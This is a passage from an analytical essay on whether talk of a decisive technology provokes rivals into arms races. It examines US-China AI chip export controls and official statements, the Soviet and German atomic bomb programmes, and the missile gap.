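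The clearest comparison of actions, private statements and public statements comes from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union pressed the Western powers to leave West Berlin. For *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents containing private statements, public statements and White House assessments of Soviet resolve, and analysed them with statistical learning methods. Material actions influenced the White House more than either kind of statement, and private statements influenced it more than public ones, which were noisier. Katagiri and Min's explanation is that policymakers receive far more information than they can absorb and struggle to find the signals in it.

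On that evidence, American race talk should have little influence in Beijing, because nearly all of it is public and it comes from many speakers who contradict one another. But that evidence concerns how the White House judged whether the Soviets would fight over one city, and a declaration about AGI also spreads an idea. A Chinese leader might learn nothing about American resolve from Aschenbrenner's essays and still come to believe that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. Chinese scientists can judge the technical argument for themselves, so it would hardly matter whether the speaker was bluffing.

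Listeners' existing beliefs affect how they respond even to costly signals. *Price of Peace* reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the costly signal polarised opinion. The respondents were not officials, but Weinberger's reaction to Gorbachev suggests that officials can behave in much the same way.

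### The chip controls and the Sullivan speech

Washington sent China its most expensive message about AI on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay hostile to the controls, lists Nvidia, AMD, Applied Materials and the Dutch company ASML among the firms harmed by the controls that began then, and puts the cost of the disruption at hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay does not explain how the figure was calculated, but the United States almost certainly gave up a lot of trade.

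The controls do not fit neatly into either of Fearon's categories. Companies bore most of the cost, which lasts only as long as the controls do. The controls also did little to tie the president's hands, since the administration could loosen them without asking Congress. They showed that Washington was willing to accept the cost at the time, but gave little evidence of how long it would remain willing.

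The motive for banning the chips was also ambiguous. The official reasons concerned weapons and the Chinese military, including supercomputers that could model weapons. But a government might ban the chips for those reasons alone or to hold back China's economy as a whole.

Three weeks earlier, on 16 September 2022, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had told a technology summit in a keynote speech that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said that was no longer enough for advanced chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Boston Global Forum, 2022).

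Suppose Chinese analysts had thought there was a 40% chance that the controls were meant to hold back China as a whole. The ban itself would hardly change this estimate, since it suited both that aim and a purely military one. If they thought an official with the broad aim would talk like Sullivan half the time, and one with only the military aim a tenth of the time, Sullivan's speech would raise their estimate to about 77%. The speech could do this without any sacrifice on his part because an official with the narrower aim would have had little to gain from alarming Beijing.

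That calculation probably overstates the speech's effect. Yarhi-Milo cites an Obama adviser's account, published ten years earlier, in which Chinese officials already regarded American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". People who believed that would have been suspicious without Sullivan's speech. The ban on chipmaking tools also gave them evidence for their belief, because it hampered Chinese factories that might have supplied civilian customers.

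Officials can alarm a rival with words more easily than they can reassure it. Sullivan later tried to narrow the meaning of the controls, calling them tailored measures in April 2023 and denying that they were a technology blockade. A government that did want to hold China back would have said the same, so Beijing had good reason to believe his September speech and doubt the one in April.

### How China responded to the controls

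China wanted its own chip industry long before the American export controls of October 2022. Its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, set a target of producing 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. The state raised about 139 billion yuan for its first national chip fund in 2014, about 204 billion for the second in 2019, and 344 billion for the third in 2024. The fund grew by almost half before the controls and by about two-thirds after them, which fits the view that the controls spurred Beijing to spend more, but three funds are too few to establish a trend. The 2019 increase came when hardly any American official was talking about AGI, and it may itself have been partly a reaction to American acts, since Washington had cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers in 2018 and blacklisted its larger competitor Huawei in May 2019.

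According to its annual reports, Huawei spent 131.7 billion yuan on research and development in 2019, or 15.3% of its revenue, and 161.5 billion in 2022, or 25.1%. Much of the rise in the share came from a fall in revenue, but the amount spent also grew. Huawei is one firm with strong official backing, so its case cannot show what Chinese firms did in general, and its spending might have grown without the blacklist. Still, losing access to essential suppliers is a much more direct reason to do more research than a speech is.

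Controls and retaliation then alternated. The Cairo Review describes the April 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier limits, and China's retaliation, which by May included bans on critical minerals and rare earths. The author also thinks that the models DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025 showed that Chinese firms could still build advanced AI. DeepSeek used some chips that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell, so its success does not show that strict controls would have had no effect.

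By late 2026 much of the response concerned ordinary manufacturing. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), published by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had a monthly capacity of about 1.12 million wafers at the end of September, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. That growth of roughly 10% includes many chips unrelated to AI. Industry expert Xiang Ligang, quoted in the article, named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. He expected the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for some time, but thought China could do as well or better at making practical AI affordable.

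China's effort to make its own chips looks like an attempt to become harder to cut off from foreign supply. It would need domestic chips to build AGI, but it would need them just as much to run factories and online services, so the effort doesn't show whether Chinese leaders regard AGI as a superweapon.

### The H200 and other reversals

Washington has also eased its controls more than once. In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the idea was to sell enough to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that senior Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that regulators had discouraged companies from buying the chip.

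This episode is better evidence than the Sullivan speech that words affect how a rival interprets an act, because it involved a concession. Selling chips to China could have looked like a step back from the race, but Lutnick presented it as a way to keep China dependent, and Beijing apparently believed him. However, the report relied on unnamed sources, and Chinese regulators had other reasons to steer companies away from the H20, including doubts about its security and a wish to support Huawei.

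In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. Large exports would be strong evidence against a plan to keep China down, but permission to export is not much more than another statement until the chips arrive. Reports in July 2026 described the resulting exports as "minimal". The small volumes are hard to interpret because Washington could have caused them with its conditions, or Beijing by discouraging purchases.

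On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again with a rule aimed at Chinese companies that use American chips in data centres abroad. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence for any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The licence requirement for data centres does not cover the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, which suggests that the officials who wrote it had other uses of AI in mind.

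Chinese analysts could see the rule's timing as a bargaining move, a response to a scandal, or a victory for officials who want to hold China back. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the rule came out just as Trump set off to meet Xi, and he often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings. It also followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over sales of Nvidia's chips.

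By then Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip family that includes the H200, according to Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the paper that companies intending to run AI models on the H200 would have to revise their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to Chinese chips. He may be right, but Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in convincing Americans that the controls will backfire. The same article reports that Representative Michael McCaul expected bipartisan support in the next Congress for legislation on chip exports. A law would constrain the president in a way that the rules of 2022 and 2026 did not, and Chinese planners would have less reason to wait for the next reversal.

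### Words as a guide to acts

If words matter mainly because they help a rival interpret acts, they should matter most when the act has several plausible purposes and the speaker helped to decide on it. Sullivan and Lutnick both met those conditions. Aschenbrenner and the commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI do not control policy, so Beijing had no American project to interpret in light of what they wrote. Trump has more control over policy than any of them, but his slogan about winning AI does not explain why he would sell the H200 to China one year and tighten the rules the next.

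The historical evidence fits this view fairly well. Acts outweighed words in the Berlin Crisis, and personal contact with Gorbachev helped Reagan interpret his concessions. But the evidence also shows a limit, because the meaning of a signal depends partly on the observer. Vance and Brzezinski served the same president but disagreed about what the Soviets were doing. A Chinese official who has long suspected containment will take Sullivan's speech as confirmation and the H200 sales as a trick to keep China dependent, whatever Americans say about either.

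American words can also affect China indirectly, by influencing what Washington does. The Cairo Review article traces the chip controls partly to people who worked on AI safety and came to fear that an authoritarian state might reach AGI first. If that is right, talk of a decisive lead helped produce the controls, and Beijing reacted to them whether or not it had heard the talk. But the article opposes the controls and offers little evidence of what the officials who wrote them were thinking. The first controls also came out weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when few people in Washington were interested in AGI, and the stated reasons were military. The account is more plausible for the later rounds, when American officials were openly talking about a race.

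## The atomic bomb: fear of Germany and the Soviet response to Hiroshima

Historians can read many of the American, British and Soviet files on the atomic bomb, but nobody outside China's leadership can read the files that would show how it interpreted Sullivan's speech or the chip controls. The bomb therefore allows a closer check on the critics' five-link chain than anything that has yet happened with AI. An important difference is that by 1941 physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed and roughly what it would destroy, whereas nobody can be so definite about superintelligence.

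### The fear of a German bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission. Physicists elsewhere soon saw that it might make a bomb possible and that Germany might build one first. In a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, Einstein (1939) cited as evidence of German intentions that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German diplomat belonged to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. The letter reached Roosevelt only in October, according to the Library of Congress (2020). He appointed a committee with an initial budget of $6,000.

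The suspicion was correct, although the evidence for it was thin. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) recounts that the German army's ordnance office started a uranium project in 1939.

The urgency about building a bomb came from Britain. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons, and the British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to check their work. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that a bomb was feasible. It added that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be caught without such a decisive weapon. This argument closely resembles the superweapon framing of AGI, but the committee made it in a secret report.

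American officials read the report that summer. According to *The Manhattan Project*, it also reminded them that the Germans had devoted a large part of a leading Berlin institute to uranium research since the spring of 1940. In October Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, briefed Roosevelt, who told him to explore the idea. A month later the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that within a few years fission explosives might become the "predominant factor in military action".

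Germany was by then close to giving up. Early in 1942 its army judged that no bomb would be ready in time for the war and handed most of the research to civilian bodies. That year Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he would need to build one. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. The historian David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the main account of the Soviet project, tells this story in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). He has seen an estimate that the whole German effort involved about 1,000 people. The US Army took over the American project in the summer of 1942, as the German one was shrinking. The American project cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

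Historians still argue about why the Germans failed. Thomas Powers thinks Heisenberg knew how to build a bomb and hid it. Peierls, who had been Heisenberg's assistant, said Heisenberg was bad at arithmetic. Holloway leans towards an explanation in between, that Heisenberg never tried hard enough to find out what a bomb would take. Whatever the reason, the Germans were not responding to the Americans, because they had no idea how far the Americans had got. On 6 August 1945 Heisenberg was a prisoner in an English country house fitted with hidden microphones. When he heard the first BBC report of Hiroshima, he supposed that some amateur had fooled the Americans into calling the weapon an atomic bomb.

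### After the fear had lapsed

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers, into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out what nuclear work the Germans had done. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers captured in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no significant bomb programme. Some of his colleagues may have been less sure. Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a compilation that disputes the usual account, includes a letter of March 1945, apparently by the astronomer Gerard Kuiper, who thought the Allies might still lose if "certain high explosives are developed in time". *Forgotten Creators* takes this to mean a nuclear weapon, though the phrase could refer to something else.

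Goudsmit's finding did not slow the work. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos because the German threat had gone. He had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could stop Hitler from using one, and he resigned at the end of 1944 when he learned the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. In an essay published four decades later, he recalled that some colleagues had stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and that others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan. He also remembered Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the project was to subdue the Russians. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge in September 1942, he regarded Russia as the enemy and ran the project on that basis.

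Fear of Germany started the project, but by the time that fear faded, the project had other justifications and a great deal of money had already been spent on it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that he would have "never lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail. He may have overestimated his letter's importance, since it led at first only to a committee with $6,000 to spend, and the British calculations would have reached Washington without it.

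The German case supports only part of the critics' causal chain. Nobody in Berlin had declared that fission would decide the war. The Americans inferred the danger from the physics, the uranium embargo and what they knew of Hitler, and fear led them to accelerate, hide their work and attack a Norwegian plant that was making heavy water for the Germans. The Germans did not know about the American programme, so it could not frighten them into speeding up. By the definition used here, this was not a race, since only one side was speeding up because of the other. The case does show that a government can badly overestimate a rival that has made no provocative claims, which makes it harder to believe that silence alone would keep China and the United States from racing for AGI.

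### The Soviet project before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists began with the same published papers as everyone else. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. By 1941 their colleagues Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had worked out that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile uranium. They built on a paper by Peierls, who had wondered whether he should publish it. The German invasion in June 1941 stopped nearly all this work.

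Flerov kept arguing for it among colleagues and officials, without success. He then noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the Americans must have a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union needed a programme of its own. The American physicist Herbert York, quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, said that Igor Golovin, later an assistant to the head of the Soviet project, also thought the Americans' failure to respond to Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery helped convince Soviet scientists that a secret American project existed. American scientists had kept quiet to avoid helping Germany, but physicists in the Soviet Union, an ally, inferred from their silence what they were doing.

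How far Flerov's letter influenced Stalin is uncertain. A reviewer of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books doubts that the letter would have made a difference by itself, because spies had already brought much better information. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents recruited at Cambridge, had passed on the MAUD report. Soviet leaders therefore had a secret, authoritative document claiming that a decisive weapon was possible and that Britain meant to build it, but they did nothing with it for about a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. According to an intelligence officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Beria thought the enemy was trying to draw the Soviet Union into huge spending on "work which had no future". Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb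 Geographies*, give the secret reports more credit for turning the Kremlin's attention to its nuclear scientists, but the response was modest.

Stalin also received intelligence about German work on the bomb in 1942. On 28 September he signed the State Committee of Defence's decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), which required the Academy of Sciences to report within about six months on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The decree also gave the scientists until 1 January to design and build a plant for separating uranium isotopes, but by February they had only a draft design, according to the Council of the People's Commissars' *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943).

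Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist from Leningrad, took charge and founded Laboratory No. 2 in April 1943. Like Beria, he saw the intelligence reports, but he could not show them to most of his colleagues, who credited him with remarkable intuition. His superiors gave him little support beyond the reports, and in September 1944 he pleaded with Beria for more, according to the Wilson Center. Beria took over the project at the end of that year, and it began to move faster.

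Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, sent Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet intelligence also reported that the Americans would test a bomb on about 10 July 1945, six days before the actual test. Stalin still did not order a crash programme. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for the laboratory, including support staff.

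### The crash programme

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that created a Special Committee of nine men under Beria to supervise all work on atomic energy, including building a bomb. Two of the nine, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists. The committee had its own account at the state bank, and no other organisation could interfere with its plants or demand information about them. Stalin also told Beria to step up spying on foreign uranium industries and bombs.

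In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" without worrying about cost, though the war had killed some 26 million Soviet people. That June the USSR Council of Ministers, in *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946), ordered a new design bureau to build counterparts of the two American bomb types.

| Date | Size of the Soviet project | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Laboratory No. 2 has 100 staff, including support personnel | Kovalchuk and colleagues |
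| Early 1945 | About 1,000 people in total, or fewer | Holloway's estimate |
| May 1945 | Beria and Kurchatov ask for 400 more people | Holloway |
| 1950 | Up to 460,000 people | CIA estimate, in Carnegie Quarterly |
| 1951 | More than 600,000 people | Soviet official figures, in Holloway |

Few of the 600,000 were scientists. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and over 200,000 worked in construction. More than 100,000 prospected and mined inside the Soviet Union, and about as many worked in the laboratories, enrichment plants and plutonium centre. The Soviets needed so many miners because they were short of uranium. Under Groves, the Americans had tried to worsen the shortage by buying up the world's supply, and in December 1945 he claimed to control about 90% of it. Once Soviet geologists searched in earnest, they found large deposits, first in Soviet-occupied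 Germany.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a copy of the American plutonium design with a yield of about 20 kilotons. American officials were shocked that it came so soon, though Kurchatov had originally promised it for 1947. Holloway's book estimates that without spies, Soviet scientists would have needed until 1951 or 1952.

### What changed Stalin's mind

Stalin had known about the secret Allied project for years, but had done little more in response than set up a laboratory. American hostility in the spring of 1945 did not change his priorities either. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to come under Soviet occupation, and Groves had a uranium plant near Berlin bombed. Soviet intelligence knew about the removal. Moscow responded by sending its own scientists to look for uranium, and they found 100 tons,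 which Kurchatov thought saved a year on his first reactor.

Peace does not explain the timing either, although it freed men and materials. The war in Europe had ended more than three months before 20 August, and the request for 400 people came after most of the fighting had stopped.

At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. According to Truman's memoirs, Stalin replied that he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary heard only a thank you, and Stalin's interpreter saw him nod and say nothing. In their memoirs, Molotov, Marshal Zhukov and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko each recalled Stalin talking afterwards about speeding up the Soviet project or about the Americans using the bomb to shape the peace. No decree followed until after Hiroshima, but this is weak evidence that Truman's remark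 had no effect, because the bombing came only thirteen days after the conversation and Stalin spent most of that time at the conference.

Hiroshima still came as a surprise. Carnegie Quarterly credits Fuchs with reporting a plan to use the bomb against Japan, but Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of one. The bombing proved that the weapon worked, that it was more destructive than Soviet intelligence had suggested, and that the Americans would drop it on a city. Truman announced it the same day, describing a $2 billion gamble and saying that the United States would not disclose how it made the bomb. Nobody can separate the effect of the attack from that of the announcement, but the announcement alone seems unlikely to have persuaded Beria, who had doubted his own spies.

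According to Radchenko in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, Stalin told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka in November 1945 that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He may have been hiding his fear, but he had also read reports from Soviet diplomats in Japan who played down the damage, and he did not expect a war for another twenty or thirty years. But he feared that the United States would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. Radchenko adds that he wanted the bomb as the mark of a great power.

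This fits the chain, but not in the form critics usually give it. Stalin doubted that the bomb was militarily decisive, but he built it because of what he took to be American intentions. A Chinese leader might likewise invest heavily in AGI without believing that it would disarm nuclear states, if he thought Washington would use a lead to bully him. The Soviet case also gives little support to the idea that a claim alone can start a race. The claim that the bomb would be decisive was in Moscow's files from 1941, but Stalin made building one his first priority only after the Americans had used theirs.

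### How the response confirmed the fear

The chain's fourth step, in which the leading power takes the rival's reaction as proof, is well documented for the years after 1945. Stalin thought any concession would show that atomic pressure worked and would bring more demands, so he told his diplomats to be stubborn. In September 1945, at a conference in London, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, joked to Molotov that if the Soviets kept stalling he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov did not give way. Holloway says in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that the bomb made Stalin more determined to show he could not be intimidated.

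Western governments read the stubbornness as aggression. In February 1946 Stalin made a speech arguing that imperialism caused wars and that the Soviet Union had to prepare for them, and Holloway thinks it alarmed the West more than it should have. The Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, which Stalin meant partly as a show of nerve, helped bring about NATO. Each side ended up with better evidence of the other's hostility than it had started with, as the spiral model predicts. But the deterrence model also fits these years, since Stalin was imposing communist governments across Eastern Europe and would probably have done so without the atomic bomb.

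The Soviet test of August 1949 then frightened the Americans, and on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. His announcement is the best example in the Soviet record of a public statement speeding up a rival. Soviet physicists had been studying a hydrogen bomb since 1948, after Fuchs reported on American work. In the summer of 1949 they advised Beria to go ahead, and he did nothing. Within weeks of Truman's announcement, Beria asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them in late February. Beria explained in his covering letter that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but the Soviet Union needed it because the enemy was going to have it.

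The delay was partly because Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test in the summer of 1949, and by February 1950 he had time for the next project. Truman had also announced a government programme, which is much more than an analyst's claim that such a weapon would be decisive. Even so, his words had more effect than the American test of a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. Soviet officials could not measure the explosion and were not sure it was a hydrogen bomb, and they paid it much less attention. A rival that cannot see inside a laboratory may learn more from what a president says than from a test. The same applies to AI, where a new model's abilities are largely invisible until its developer describes them.

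### The warnings

Several scientists and officials predicted much of this. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project before the bomb was ready, without revealing how to make one. He argued that the Soviets would build a bomb anyway, so the American advantage was temporary, and that an early approach might lead the two countries to treat the weapon as a common danger and cooperate. Roosevelt listened kindly, but that September he agreed with Churchill to keep the secret and to have Bohr watched for leaks. The same month Bush and James Conant, another leader of American war research, sent a memorandum to the war secretary, Henry Stimson. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) counts it among the early proposals for international control. Bush and Conant expected any capable country to catch up within three or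 four years.

Szilard, who had helped start the American programme out of fear of Germany, now tried to prevent a race with the Soviet Union. In a memorandum he gave to Byrnes before the first test, he warned that demonstrating the bomb would set off a race to produce more bombs.

The most precise forecast came from seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the chemist and physicist James Franck. In June 1945 they argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed showing the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. They wrote that the Americans could not rely on secrecy, since Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Without an effective international agreement, they predicted, the arms race would begin in earnest no later than "the morning after our first demonstration" that such weapons existed. They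 thought other nations might need three or four years to make up the American lead, and the Soviet Union took four.

Franck and his colleagues also thought that if an agreement looked unlikely, it would be better to postpone even a harmless demonstration of the bomb, because this would delay the arms race. Stalin's conduct before Hiroshima suggests that they were right about timing, although they did not know how much Moscow's spies had already learned. He knew about the American project and still did not hurry to build a bomb. Nobody knows how long that would have lasted if the American arsenal had grown in secret while his spies reported on it.

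Stimson had thought of the bomb as a "master card" in dealing with the Soviets, but he changed his mind after seeing what it had done. On 11 September 1945 he advised Truman to approach Moscow directly and offer to stop work on bombs if the Soviets and the British would do the same. He wrote that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". Byrnes made his joke in London within days. The cabinet was divided, and Truman did not take up Stimson's idea of a direct approach. Holloway was struck that Moscow and Washington had no substantive discussion about the bomb until June 1946, when the United Nations took up the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control.

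### Whether an earlier approach would have worked

Some writers think Stimson might have succeeded. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) reposts an essay, written half a century after the war, which argues that the United States and the Soviet Union might well have reached an agreement to check the spread of nuclear weapons. Radchenko's evidence gives this some support, because in August 1945 Stalin still hoped to manage the postwar world with Truman. He planned to land troops on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, asked Truman to agree, and called off the landing after Truman refused. Radchenko sees this as an attempt to save the relationship, and thinks the implicit threat of the bomb then made cooperation steadily less likely.

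Holloway shared Bohr's view when he began his research but later gave it up. "Even if Stalin had been informed, he would still have wanted a bomb," he wrote. Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger, and a Soviet bomb was the obvious way to end it. He suspected that international control was a scheme to make the monopoly permanent, and Holloway does not think Stalin would have accepted the Baruch Plan even on better terms.

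Holloway thinks Truman should have followed the advice of the committee that counselled him on the bomb and told Stalin plainly at Potsdam that the Americans had it, knew the Soviets were working on one, and wanted to talk about what to do after the war. This might have made relations somewhat less hostile, but Holloway adds that Stalin might have heard it as a threat. Jervis's warning that rivals may disbelieve reassurance applies especially to Stalin, who already knew about the bomb and knew that his allies had kept it from him.

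On that account, the chain's last step holds only in its weak form. The Soviet bomb programme had existed since 1942, so American conduct in 1945 did not create it, and no likely change of tone would have ended it. The bombing of Hiroshima turned a laboratory of a few hundred people into an industry of several hundred thousand, and so brought forward a weapon that Stalin would have wanted as soon as he was convinced that it mattered. Better diplomacy might have reduced the scale or hostility of what followed, depending on how Stalin would have responded to an offer he never received. The review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* complains that Holloway treats Stalin as the sole decision-maker, and credits Beria with directing the atomic espionage from the start and first drawing Stalin's attention to the Allied plans. An American offer would therefore have had to get past Beria, who had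 long suspected that what he learned from the West was bait.

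## The missile gap and Star Wars

The atomic bomb is an obvious precedent for AGI because an arms race followed it, so it is a poor guide to how often talk of a decisive weapon provokes a rival. Two later Cold War episodes help because the rival responded differently in each. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, and the United States sped up its missile programmes. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a defence that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight, and the Soviet Union mostly carried on with projects it had already begun.

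### Khrushchev's missiles

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and in the 1950s nobody could shoot one down. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Khrushchev greatly exaggerated these successes, saying in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. The missile tested in 1957 was too unwieldy to make a good weapon, and the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational site, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the episode by Bird and Bird. When his son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans believing in Soviet power, as Greg Thielmann recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile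 Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

Many Americans believed in the missile gap. In June 1959 CIA analysts accepted as fact that the Soviet Union had begun mass-producing missiles. Their main worry was that the United States kept most of its nuclear weapons on bombers, at bases that missiles could hit with little warning. A *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian gives three forecasts of the Soviet force. Soviet planners could be confident of severely damaging most American bomber bases in one salvo by about mid-1961 if the Air Force was right, or by late that year if the CIA was. Khrushchev had only claimed to have the missiles, and American analysts worked out for themselves why they might be decisive.

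The forecasts fell as the evidence improved:

| Estimate of Soviet ICBM strength in 1961 | Missiles or launchers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast for mid-1961, made before satellite photographs | 140–200 | Office of the Historian |
| Air Force forecast for mid-1961, made in 1960 | About 200 | Bird and Bird |
| Army and Navy forecast for mid-1961, made in 1960 | About 50 | Bird and Bird |
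| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | Office of the Historian |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | Office of the Historian |
| Actual number | 4 | Day |

Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

The error lasted because U-2 spy planes could photograph only part of the Soviet Union, and Air Force generals could always argue that the missing missiles were somewhere else. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The agencies then made what they called a "sharp downward revision" in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), published by the Office of the Historian.

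Air Force intelligence still disagreed, partly because it took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial ICBM force. This was weak evidence, because a government that was bluffing would have behaved aggressively too.

The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, as did Democrats who accused Eisenhower of neglecting defence. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and Day shows that the CIA's director had briefed him on Soviet missiles that July. Khrushchev's boasts therefore spread partly because some Americans had their own reasons to repeat them.

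### The build-ups that followed

After Sputnik, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Kennedy's first defence plan tripled the rate of building Polaris missile submarines and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. When it became clear that the gap favoured the United States, the administration kept the plan as a hedge in case Soviet factories still turned out many missiles. In December 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it", according to a transcript on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2014). By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 launchers on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, McNamara (1967) said in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*.

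Khrushchev's boasts caused only part of the American reaction. The successful Soviet missile test and Sputnik would have alarmed Americans anyway, and the United States was already developing several ICBMs, the first of which entered service in September 1959. The strategist Wohlstetter (1974) also disputed that there was an American spending spree. He argued that American strategic budgets fell almost exponentially from their 1956–61 high, and that after the brief missile gap the United States underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than it had overestimated them. If he was right about the budgets, the gap did more to change what Washington bought than to raise the total it spent. The gap probably also made the build-up harder to stop, since the orders remained after the evidence that had justified them was discredited in 1961.

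The Soviet force then grew quickly. A later American estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, put it at 205 to 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964 and forecast 250 to 350 for mid-1965. Kennedy's build-up came first, but it may not have been the main cause. In September 1961, American analysts believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their clumsy early missiles and press on with a smaller type. The analysts thought that work on one launch complex for the smaller missiles, at Yur'ya, had begun in autumn 1959, more than a year before Kennedy took office, and that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. American missiles might have made the final force larger, but the Soviet Union would have built a substantial force without them.

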